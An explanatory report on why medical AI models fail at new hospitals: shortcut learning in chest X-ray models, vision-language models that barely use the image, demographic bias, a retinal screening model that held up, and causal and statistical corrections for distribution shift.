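Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many developers took images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 covid-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and ordinary X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

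The researchers then trained networks on the images from Spain, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. Performance again fell sharply on images from elsewhere, and simpler models did not help. The fall remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted visible signs of the disease, so the many infected patients in Spain without such signs could not fully explain it.

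More careful data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether an image's sharpness or contrast alone reveals its label. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but detected neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks learned to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees don't contain this information, but X-ray machines and clinical sites differ in ways that can be related to what people in different places eat and drink.

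Neural networks learned to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the accuracy of these predictions as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary, calls it moderate for the beans. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little success, because a network that could no longer use one would learn another.

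### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Heat maps highlighted the ink in the melanoma study and the markers in the pneumonia and covid-19 studies. They can suggest that a model uses a shortcut, but only an experiment can show how much the model relies on it.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the text markers between an X-ray from a patient with covid-19 and one from a patient without it. The predicted odds of covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. When they moved the shoulders in another uninfected patient's X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the covid-19 images, the odds rose about 700-fold.

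A heat map that highlights the expected region is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which feature of that region the model used. A bright patch over the chest, for example, could reflect either the drain or the collapsed lung. *Mask of Truth*, which tested networks on images with some regions covered, raises a similar concern about photographs of the retina, where a network that detects glaucoma may depend on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it.

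Other shortcuts have no particular location. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 squares were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The cause could be image processing or compression, which affects the whole picture. Covering the markers would not remove such a shortcut, but it can help when the marker is the main problem. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study in which covering the text on X-rays improved performance and moved the highlighted areas towards the bones.

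A heat map highlights some part of an image even when the task makes no sense. The networks that predicted beer drinking from knee images had heat maps too, and someone who believed the predictions might have taken the bright areas for signs of drinking.

Testing a model at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray about as reliably at new hospitals as at the original ones. If covid-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still perform well at the second.

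### Do newer models use the image?

A more direct test is to change the image and keep the question the same. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. For comparison, it also tested a classifier that used only the image and two language models that received only the question. Most of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

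The researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the right answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that read every X-ray correctly would change none of its answers when the right answer stayed the same and all of them when it reversed. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the five models, changed 22% of its correct answers when the right answer stayed the same and only 54% when it reversed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 14% and 15%, respectively, so its answers hardly depended on what the X-ray showed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

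Ordinary accuracy hid this. A language model given no images scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the five vision-language models. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, better than Gemma, mainly because it usually answered yes. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for patients with the finding and patients without it. On questions that required the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only model and 50% for guessing.

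Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight systems were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

A model with good average accuracy can also fail on one disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models whose performance collapses on particular findings. Its main result held on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, so poor labels are unlikely to explain the failure.

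### Age, sex and race

Neural networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether disease models use this information as a shortcut, and what happens when developers correct the models that do.

The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) describes 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a pneumothorax or the absence of any abnormality. The networks missed disease more often in some groups than in others, and the rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Networks that stored more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. This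 suggests that they used the information, although a network can store something without using it.

The researchers tried several corrections, such as giving more weight to some groups in training or removing demographic information from the network's internal representation of the image. For an enlarged heart, the best methods closed a 20-point gap between the age groups with almost no loss in AUROC. But for X-rays without any abnormality, the calibration of fairer networks tended to differ more between groups.

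The corrections did not reliably carry over to X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The relationship was weak in three more, and fairness carried over better in the other eight.

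One uncorrected network, trained at Stanford, wrongly cleared ill men and ill women there about equally often. In Boston, its rate of wrongly clearing ill patients was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. On average, the networks that stayed fairest at new hospitals were those that stored the least demographic information, not those with the smallest gap between groups at the hospital where they were trained.

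Removing all such information is not always right, since sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues think a model should rely on a characteristic only to the extent that it affects the disease.

A performance gap between demographic groups can also come from a different shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. Chest drains were more common in one sex than the other, and when the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference in performance was no longer significant. Correcting for sex alone might therefore have left the cause in place.

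Larger models have not removed these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading chest X-ray model on five public datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were consistently larger than radiologists'.

### A retinal model that held up

A model has worked well in everyday use at detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Google and its sister company Verily developed a system called ARDA, which has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked photographs from 4,537 of these patients, taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Three ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

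Among photographs clear enough to grade, ARDA detected 97.0% of cases of severe or more advanced disease and correctly ruled it out in 96.4% of the other patients. It rated the severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral, so every patient with severe disease would have seen a specialist. Earlier tests in the United States, France and Thailand gave similar results for moderate or worse disease, with sensitivities of 96% to 98% (at the more sensitive setting if a test used two). *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the Thai test the algorithm detected 97% of cases and human graders only 74%.

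The Indian figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists eventually agreed, which would tend to exclude the hardest cases. ARDA also rejected 20.9% of the photographs as too poor to grade, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and it rejected 32.5% of those from people over 60. Patients with a rejected photograph were referred too, so at least 36% of the sample would have needed a referral, although only about 10% of those with gradable photographs had disease that threatened their sight. Several of the researchers worked for Google or Verily.

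Retinopathy screening differs from the chest X-ray tasks in several ways that may explain the better results. Doctors grade retinopathy by what is visible in the photograph, so the label describes the image. A diagnosis of pneumonia also depends on symptoms that an X-ray cannot show. Ophthalmologists assigned the test labels by examining the photographs, whereas a program extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from written reports. Most patients are also screened before treatment, so their photographs should contain fewer signs of a doctor's earlier suspicion.

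ARDA's developers trained it on more than 130,000 images from an American screening collection and on three datasets from Indian hospitals. Training on varied sources can help, but the pneumonia experiments show that it can also create a shortcut if the disease is much more common at one source. Tamil Nadu was not an entirely new population for ARDA, because some of the training images came from India. Brant and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered or look for shortcuts directly.

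Image quality and equipment probably matter a great deal, since other retinal models have done worse with unfamiliar cameras. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial model developed on photographs that specialists had taken with fixed cameras after widening the patients' pupils with drops. Field workers in India photographed 20,489 eyes with handheld cameras and without drops. The model detected 72.1% of the cases that needed referral and correctly classified 85.7% of the others as not needing it.

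*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports scores of 93.9% and 96.0% for a model trained on handheld photographs from 20 Indian sites. The developers tested it by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same dataset, so those scores do not show how it would perform with another camera.

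## Which differences between hospitals break a model, and do causal methods help?

If only the frequency of the disease differs at a new hospital, the model's probabilities will be wrong, but developers can correct them with one multiplication. If the disease presents differently, or staff measure or define it differently, no such general correction exists. Knowing what causes what helps developers tell these cases apart, but it has been less useful for choosing a model's inputs. In a comparison of 16 prediction tasks, models that used every available input always did better in new places than models that used only causes of the outcome.

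### A more common disease

Suppose developers take the fever model to a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease instead of 10%. Fever still occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. Castro and colleagues call this a prevalence shift because the disease is more common but its symptoms are the same.

The correct probabilities follow from Bayes's rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. The likelihood ratio of fever is still 4. Only the prior odds, the odds of disease before anyone takes a temperature, have changed, from 1/9 to 3/7. Developers can therefore multiply the old posterior odds by

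(3/7) / (1/9) = 27/7 = 3.86.

For a patient with a fever, the odds of disease were 4/9 at the old hospital. At the new one they are 4/9 × 27/7 = 12/7, so P(disease | fever) rises from 31% to 12/19, or 63%. For a patient without a fever, the odds rise from 1/36 to 3/28, and the probability rises from 2.7% to 9.7%.

This adjustment is called prior correction. In a logistic regression, it adds the natural logarithm of 27/7, or 1.35, to the baseline and leaves the weights unchanged. Without it, the fever model would predict 134 cases per 1,000 patients at a hospital that has 300, although its AUROC would still be 0.80.

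Developers need to know how common the disease is at the new hospital. Castro and colleagues suggest taking the figure from an epidemiological study, but developers can also calculate it from patients' findings. If a share p of patients has the disease, the share with a fever is 0.80p + 0.20(1 − p), or 0.20 + 0.60p. If 38% of patients have a fever, p must be 30%. This calculation doesn't require diagnosing the patients first, but it works only if 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it still have a fever.

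Developers can also create a prevalence shift by balancing the training data for a rare disease so that half of the patients have it. A fever model trained on such data would give a patient with a fever an 80% probability of disease, because a likelihood ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1. The correct probability at the original hospital would still be 31%.

### A disease that looks different

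Now suppose the disease is as common as before, but half of the patients with the disease and half of those without it have taken a drug that removes fever. This is a manifestation shift, a change in how the disease appears in the data. Of the 100 patients with the disease, 40 now have a fever, as do 90 of the 900 without it. P(disease | fever) is still 31% (40/130), but P(disease | no fever) rises to 6.9% (60/870).

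| | Original hospital | Disease in 30% of patients | Half take a fever drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(disease given fever) | 31% | 63% | 31% |
| P(disease given no fever) | 2.7% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| P(fever given disease) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| P(fever given no disease) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| AUROC of the fever model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Prior correction cannot fix this, because the prior odds have not changed. Suppose the developers noticed that the model predicted only 64 cases when there were 100, and raised its baseline until it gave patients without a fever the correct probability of 6.9%. It would then give patients with a fever a probability of 54% instead of the correct 31%.

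Estimating the frequency of the disease from the share of patients with a fever also fails. Only 13% have a fever, and no possible value of p makes 0.20 + 0.60p that small, so the developers can at least tell that something else has changed. But if half of a hospital's patients had the disease and half took the drug, 25% would have a fever, and the formula would give a p of 8%, which is believable but far below the true 50%.

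Castro and colleagues conclude that correcting a manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. In this example, an extra column recording who took the drug would be enough to correct the shift. The model can keep its old probabilities for the 500 patients who did not take it. It should give the other 500 a probability of 10%, because their temperatures no longer carry any information about the disease.

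### Changes in measurement and definition

A thermometer that reads too low would also hide some fevers, so it could produce the same table as the drug. Recalibrating the thermometer would fix this, as with the monitors in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, but it would not reveal fevers hidden by a drug.

Castro and colleagues call a change in measurement an acquisition shift. For example, a model trained on brain scans from a powerful research scanner may be used on images from the weaker scanners in ordinary clinics. Developers usually try to correct for this by aligning the images and standardising their brightness. Measurements can also depend on who takes them. Butler and colleagues mention the Glasgow coma scale, a score for consciousness that can vary with the examiner, and body mass index, which is less accurate when patients report their own height and weight.

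The definition of a disease can change while the patients and instruments stay the same. Sepsis-3 replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure, so a model trained on labels based on the older Sepsis-2 definition predicts a somewhat different condition. Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

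Suppose the invented hospital began to count only severe cases as disease, and half of the cases were severe, whether or not the patient had a fever. P(disease | fever) would fall from 31% to 15%, although nobody's health had changed. Castro and colleagues call this change in labelling an annotation shift and see no clear solution. Developers may have to relabel at least part of the data.

A better test can also move patients from one category to another. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with early-stage cancer survive, and 20 of 100 with late-stage cancer. A more sensitive scan then shows that the cancer has spread in 20 of the early-stage patients, 10 of whom survive. Survival is now 70 out of 80 (88%) in the early stage and 30 out of 120 (25%) in the late stage. Both survival rates have risen, although the same people survive. Researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, and a model trained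 on the old stages would underestimate survival in both groups.

### Which probability stays the same?

Prior correction assumes that P(symptoms | disease) is the same everywhere, as Schölkopf and colleagues would expect if the disease causes the symptoms. In 1976, most statistical work on diagnosis concentrated on how often each disease produces each symptom. The statistician Dawid argued that year that this was largely inappropriate and that researchers should study P(disease | symptoms) instead, because under reasonable conditions it needs no correction for how patients were selected.

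Which side is right depends on how patients reach the hospital. Suppose the 1,000 people in the fever table are everyone in a district who feels ill. One clinic accepts everyone with a fever and a quarter of those without one. A specialist centre accepts everyone with the disease and a quarter of those without it. Other doctors have already confirmed the disease with a test that is not in the centre's records.

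| | Whole district | Clinic that selects by fever | Centre that selects by disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 445 | 325 |
| Share with the disease | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| P(disease given fever) | 31% | 31% | 64% |
| P(disease given no fever) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 10% |
| P(fever given disease) | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| P(fever given no disease) | 20% | 50% | 20% |

Dawid's probabilities still hold at the clinic but the anticausal ones do not, and the reverse is true at the specialist centre. Castro and colleagues reach the same result for images. Selecting patients by how the image looks preserves P(disease | image), while selecting them by disease preserves P(image | disease).

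A wrong assumption can damage a working model. The disease is about twice as common at the clinic as in the district, so a developer might think the fever model needs prior correction. That correction would raise P(disease | fever) from the correct 31% to 49%.

Dawid's argument seems to suit family doctors and emergency departments, since people go there because of their symptoms. But the model has to include the symptoms that brought them. If people come because of a pain that nobody records, and the disease often causes that pain, the effect on the fever table will resemble that of selection by disease. An epidemic is also different, because the disease itself becomes more common and P(disease | fever) should rise. Dawid also considered changes in the population and showed that P(disease | symptoms) often changes in a simple way, such as by adding 1.35 to the baseline of the fever model.

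When both the symptoms and the disease affect who is admitted, neither the probability of the disease given the symptoms nor the probability of the symptoms given the disease can be relied on to stay the same between hospitals. This is Berkson's bias, which made diabetes look protective against an infection in the invented town. Castro and colleagues note that correcting it generally requires assumptions about exactly how patients were selected.

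### Drawing a graph of what varies

Butler and colleagues recommend that developers draw a causal graph before choosing a correction. The developers first decide what the model should predict, which inputs it will have and where people will use it. In the graph, they then add a square for each thing that differs between places or periods, such as a hospital's prescribing policy. An arrow from a square to an input means the way that input arises may change.

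One of their examples is a screening programme for lung cancer that covers current and former smokers aged 55 to 74. If the programme also accepted people of other ages and people who had never smoked, it would find some cancers before patients had lost much weight. The graph would therefore have an arrow from screening policy to weight loss. Developers could see from this arrow that weight loss might become a weaker sign of cancer, before any data showed it.

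In another example, a model uses a protein marker called p-tau217 and prescriptions for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, to predict who will have severe dementia within two years. At a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would overestimate the risk for patients taking donepezil at a clinic that prescribes it at the first symptoms. The developers can drop prescriptions from the inputs and rely on the protein. If they have data from the second clinic, they can instead keep the prescriptions and reweight the training patients to match that clinic's prescribing policy.

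Weights can also undo the selection of patients if developers know how likely each kind of person was to be admitted. In the invented town, 60% of people with both diabetes and the infection went to hospital. Giving each of these 120 patients a weight of 1/0.60 makes the group count as 200 people, the true number in the town. The same method turns the other three groups back into 800, 900 and 8,100 people, and diabetes again raises the risk of the infection from 10% to 20%. Hospital records alone do not contain the admission rates, so someone has to collect data on people who stayed at home.

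Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a causal graph can be wrong or incomplete. They add that some differences between hospitals, such as staff routines and professional norms, may be hard to put into a graph.

### Dropping or adjusting unstable inputs

Developers can remove inputs they know are unstable, but this may leave the model with very little information. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, propose adjusting some of these inputs instead. In their example, a hospital screens for meningitis, which can make blood pressure dangerously low. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure, and doctors prescribe them for heart disease, which smoking can cause. Smoking, which is not in the record, also raises the risk of meningitis.

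Doctors at some hospitals prescribe beta blockers to smokers more readily than doctors at others. The association between beta blockers and meningitis arises through smoking, so it will also differ between hospitals, and the developers therefore remove beta blockers from the inputs. A low blood pressure reading partly indicates who takes the drug, so they have to remove blood pressure too, which leaves the model with no inputs.

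The solution is to estimate what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. Suppose beta blockers lower it by 15 points. If a patient taking them has a reading of 95, the model receives 110. The adjusted reading still falls when a patient has meningitis, but it no longer depends on the prescription. The record must show who took the drug, and the developers must estimate its effect well. The method also assumes that the effects of the drug and the disease add up.

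A careless estimate of a confounder's effect can remove part of the disease's own effect. If people on beta blockers have meningitis more often, comparing their blood pressure with everyone else's overstates the drug's effect, because meningitis caused some of the fall. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, proves that, with enough data, linear models keep at least as much of the disease's signal when the estimate of the confounder's effect accounts for the disease as when it does not. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data.

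Subbaswamy and Saria tested their method on records from 27,633 patients at one hospital, 388 of whom had sepsis that affected their blood. The main input was a measure of how slowly blood clots. Sepsis raises this measure, but drugs and transfusions also change it. To create a shift, they discarded 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. This made treatment look like a much stronger sign of sepsis than it was.

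| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, patients selected like the training data | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, patients without this selection | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Area under precision-recall curve, selected patients | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Area under precision-recall curve, unselected patients | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The adjusted model did worse on patients like those in training and better on the others. The precision-recall figures show the difference more clearly because they are sensitive to false alarms, which matter a lot when so few patients have the disease. Sepsis was also less common among the unselected patients (1.4% compared with 2%), which explains part of the fall in both models' performance, separately from any effect of unstable inputs.

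This was a favourable test because the researchers created a large shift themselves and knew exactly which inputs it affected. In a separate simulation, they added errors to the adjusted values. When the errors were large, the adjusted model did worse at the new hospital than a model that also used the unstable inputs.

### Searching for what stays the same

Developers with data from several hospitals can also look for stable inputs without drawing a graph. Invariant prediction searches for a set of inputs whose relationship with the disease is the same at every training hospital, and so may also hold at a new one.

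At one hospital from the earlier examples, doctors order a blood test mainly when they suspect the disease, and 44% of patients with an order have it. At another, doctors order the test for everyone, so 10% of patients with an order have the disease. If P(disease | fever) is 31% at both hospitals, the method will keep fever as a predictor and reject the test order.

But if the disease is more common at the second hospital, P(disease | fever) will differ as well, and the method will reject fever too. Butler and colleagues point out that invariant causal prediction, a well-known version of the method, assumes that nothing directly changes the frequency of the outcome. This seriously limits its use in diagnosis, where the outcome is the disease and its frequency often differs between hospitals. The method can also detect only differences that exist among the training hospitals, so if they all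 order the same blood test for the same reasons, the test order will look like a stable predictor.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer model that could use two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The new patients have a different skin tone, which changes the first group of symptoms and may or may not change the second. A model that uses only the causes is safe, but it ignores every symptom. Adding the second group of symptoms will improve the model if skin tone doesn't change them, and may harm it if it does.

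### Adding age and other patient characteristics

Adding an input can make a model more stable. Suppose half of the invented hospital's patients are old and half are young, and the disease affects 15% of the old and 5% of the young. Among patients with the disease, fever is equally common in both age groups, and the same is true among patients without it. At a hospital where 90% of patients are old, the disease is more common, so P(disease | fever) rises from 31% to 39%. A model that includes age gives 41% to an old patient with a fever and 17% to a young one, and both figures are right at either hospital.

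Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, show that this holds in general when a characteristic such as age affects both the disease and the measurement, and only the mix of patients changes. They point out that many models for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and chest X-rays leave such characteristics out. In one simulation, a model that left the characteristic out did worse than guessing after a large change in the mix of patients, while one that included it still did as well as possible. A method that made the model ignore the characteristic was not reliably better than leaving it out.

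The advice reverses if the characteristic does not affect the disease and is associated with it only through a confounder. That association may differ at the next hospital. In another simulation of this kind, neither model was stable, and the researchers warn that including the characteristic can make matters worse. Developers therefore need to know why a characteristic such as age is associated with the disease before they decide whether to include it.

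Blaas and colleagues also used a public collection of 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. They trained models to detect four groups of heart abnormalities and raised the share of test recordings from people over 74 in steps from 25% to 90%. Adding age to the inputs gave slight but inconsistent improvements for some abnormalities and did not lower the AUROC. One possible reason is that the abnormalities affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects the chance of having them.

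The researchers checked that each abnormality remained about as common within each age group, as their theory requires. But they had created the shift by selecting recordings from a single collection according to age, so this was almost certain to be true. Patients at a new hospital may differ in many ways from patients of the same age in the original data.

### Do causal predictors work better in new places?

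In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale, using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, meaning separate groups or settings. They selected the inputs that influence each outcome, then trained some models on these causes alone and others on all the available inputs. They tested both in domains left out of the training data.

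The models trained on all the inputs were more accurate in every task than those trained only on the causes, both in the original domain and in new ones. Nastl and Hardt also found no sign that the causal models lost less accuracy when moved to a new domain, and concluded that developers "might as well train the best possible model on all available features". Recent machine-learning methods designed to use causal structure did no better than ordinary models trained on the causes. Programs designed to discover the causes from the data either failed to run or selected inputs that worked no better than the researchers' own selection.

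The fever example shows how this can happen. A model that used only age, a cause of the disease, would have an AUROC of 0.64 with the invented age groups. When half the patients take the drug, the fever model's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65, which halves its advantage over guessing. Fever, though unstable, is still a slightly better predictor than age, and a model that used both would be better than either. A diagnostic model restricted to causes can't use symptoms, which are usually the most informative inputs.

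A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), objects that several of the supposedly causal inputs were unstable, meaning that their relationship with the outcome changed between domains. Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this before including them. The reply interprets the results as evidence that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these data, not that causal prediction fails when those assumptions hold. It also points out that some non-causal inputs were stable, which helped the models that used every input.

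This defends the theory more than its use in practice, because a cause helps a model work at a new hospital only if its effect stays the same there, and developers would have to know that before moving the model. Nastl and Hardt also report that their findings did not change when they allowed for mistakes in sorting the inputs into causes and other variables. But their comparison does not count against every method in this section. For example, adjusting a blood pressure reading for the effect of a drug keeps a symptom in the model instead of limiting the model to causes.

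The shifts in the 16 tasks may also have been too small for stability to matter. Butler and colleagues note that when a shift is weak, many approaches work well because the model hardly has to adapt. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations and in bicycle rental data. They trained models on one season and tested them on the other three, using either all the weather data or only humidity and wind speed, which a program had identified as stable.

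| | All inputs | Stable inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average error in other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Gap between smallest and largest error in other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The model with all the inputs was better on average, even in new seasons, but its errors varied three times as much as the stable model's, so the stable model offered more protection against the worst case. The better choice depends on how different the new place may be and how much harm a bad failure would do. A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals might accept a few failures for a better average, but the patients at those few hospitals would have reason to prefer the stable model.

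Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. Developers usually cannot tell from the training data which inputs are stable, and even when they can, the stable inputs may predict poorly at the hospital that wants to use the model. They propose preparing several candidate models, each based on a different guess about which inputs are stable, and then using a few labelled cases from that hospital to choose or combine them.

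They prove, for linear models with a numerical output, that this works if the candidates' errors at the new place differ enough. The number of local cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to that difference, so halving the difference doubles the number. With fewer cases, no procedure can reliably find the better candidate. Larger shifts tend to produce larger differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the new place is very different from the old one.

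To find out whether the fever model needs prior correction at a new hospital, developers could follow up 50 patients with a fever. About 15 would have the disease if the old 31% still held, and about 32 if the correct figure were 63%, so 50 patients would be enough to tell. Detecting the effect of the fever drug is much harder. Among 50 patients without a fever, the developers would expect one or two cases at the old rate of 2.7% and three or four at the new rate of 6.9%, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

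## How well do record-based models work at other hospitals and in other populations?

Models built on structured records usually rank patients somewhat less well at a new hospital, and their probabilities are often wrong there even when the ranking is as good as before. Intensive care models lose an average of about 0.04 AUROC on outside data, and more than a third lose over 0.05. Losses range from almost nothing to about 0.2, so the average is a poor predictor of the loss at any one hospital.

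### What one external test can show

An external validation covers one group of patients, one set of staff habits and one definition of the disease. A good result is evidence that a model can work outside the hospital where it was developed, but the next hospital may differ in other ways. The AUROC may also change simply because patients with the disease are easier or harder to distinguish from those without it in the new group.

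A model can score as well at a new hospital as it did where it was trained, yet do worse than a model trained at the new hospital. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) tested a sepsis model trained on eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals, on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.769, so the model seemed to have transferred without loss. But a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 on Boston patients. These patients were easier to rank by risk, and the eICU model used only part of the predictive information in their records. The paper recommends that anyone who validates a model also train one on the new hospital's own data, if there are enough patients, and report both results.

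The AUROC also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are correct, and the fever model's were wrong once the disease became more common. Epic's score for the risk of opioid abuse or overdose is a real example. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients in three American health systems for a year. The model had a good AUROC of 0.815, but it was poorly calibrated and underestimated the risk of patients who later had a problem. It classed 2,665 patients as high risk, of whom 185 were diagnosed with opioid use disorder or had an overdose. So did 2,177 patients it had not classed as high risk. A clinic that relied on these categories would miss 92% of cases.

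### Intensive care in several countries

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared four databases with a total of 311,400 intensive care stays. Two are American (eICU and MIMIC-IV), one is Swiss (HiRID) and one is Dutch (AUMCdb). They trained neural networks to predict death, and to predict every hour whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin in the next six hours. The networks generally did worse on databases they had not been trained on. The AUROC of a kidney injury model trained on the Dutch database fell by about 0.2 when it was tested on eICU. Performance dropped less when models trained on one American database were tested on the other.

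These places differed in many ways at once. Most of the Dutch patients had come to intensive care for surgery, and most of the American ones had not. Kidney injury occurred in 19% of the Dutch stays and 42% of the Boston stays. The researchers could not tell how much of that gap came from differences in the patients and how much from differences in data quality.

A separate deep-learning model for sepsis, built from 136,478 admissions in the same three countries, had an average AUROC of 0.846 on new patients from its own sites and 0.761 at other sites. Adjusting the model with 10% of the data from each new site raised the AUROC to 0.807, recovering about half of the loss.

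Performance can drop further when a model moves to a hospital whose data have not been prepared for such comparisons. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) tested a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, unchanged on 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive care units. The AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis set off an alarm about every four hours in Boston and every two hours in Berlin.

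Part of this fall came from how the model was tested. Many predictions for Boston patients without sepsis came from the hours before discharge, when patients are usually stable and easy to identify as low risk. When Lichtner compared patients with and without sepsis at similar times after admission, the fall shrank from 0.17 to 0.11.

The definition of sepsis also differed. The Berlin data contained no culture results, so patients there were counted as having a suspected infection if they had received antibiotics for at least three days. Only 74% of the Boston patients with sepsis had received antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter would presumably not have counted as cases in Berlin. The network's inputs also included a marker for each missing measurement, which can reflect local testing habits, but Lichtner did not measure how much these markers contributed to the fall.

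### What training on several hospitals gains

If a model learns from several hospitals, associations that exist at only one of them should have less influence on it. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this by training models on three of their databases and testing them on the fourth:

| Outcome | AUROC when trained and tested on the same database | Tested on AUMCdb | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
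|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.842 to 0.861 | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | 0.826 to 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | 0.741 to 0.816 | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

These pooled models did about as well as the best model trained on a single database, except for kidney injury in Switzerland. This is useful because a hospital that wants to buy a model usually cannot know in advance which single source would suit its patients best. The pooled models often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would still need to recalibrate them.

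The researchers also tried five training methods that reward a model for using relationships that hold at more than one hospital, an idea related to invariant prediction. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the pooled data. One method raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it on each of the other three databases. However, there were only three training databases, which gave these methods little to compare.

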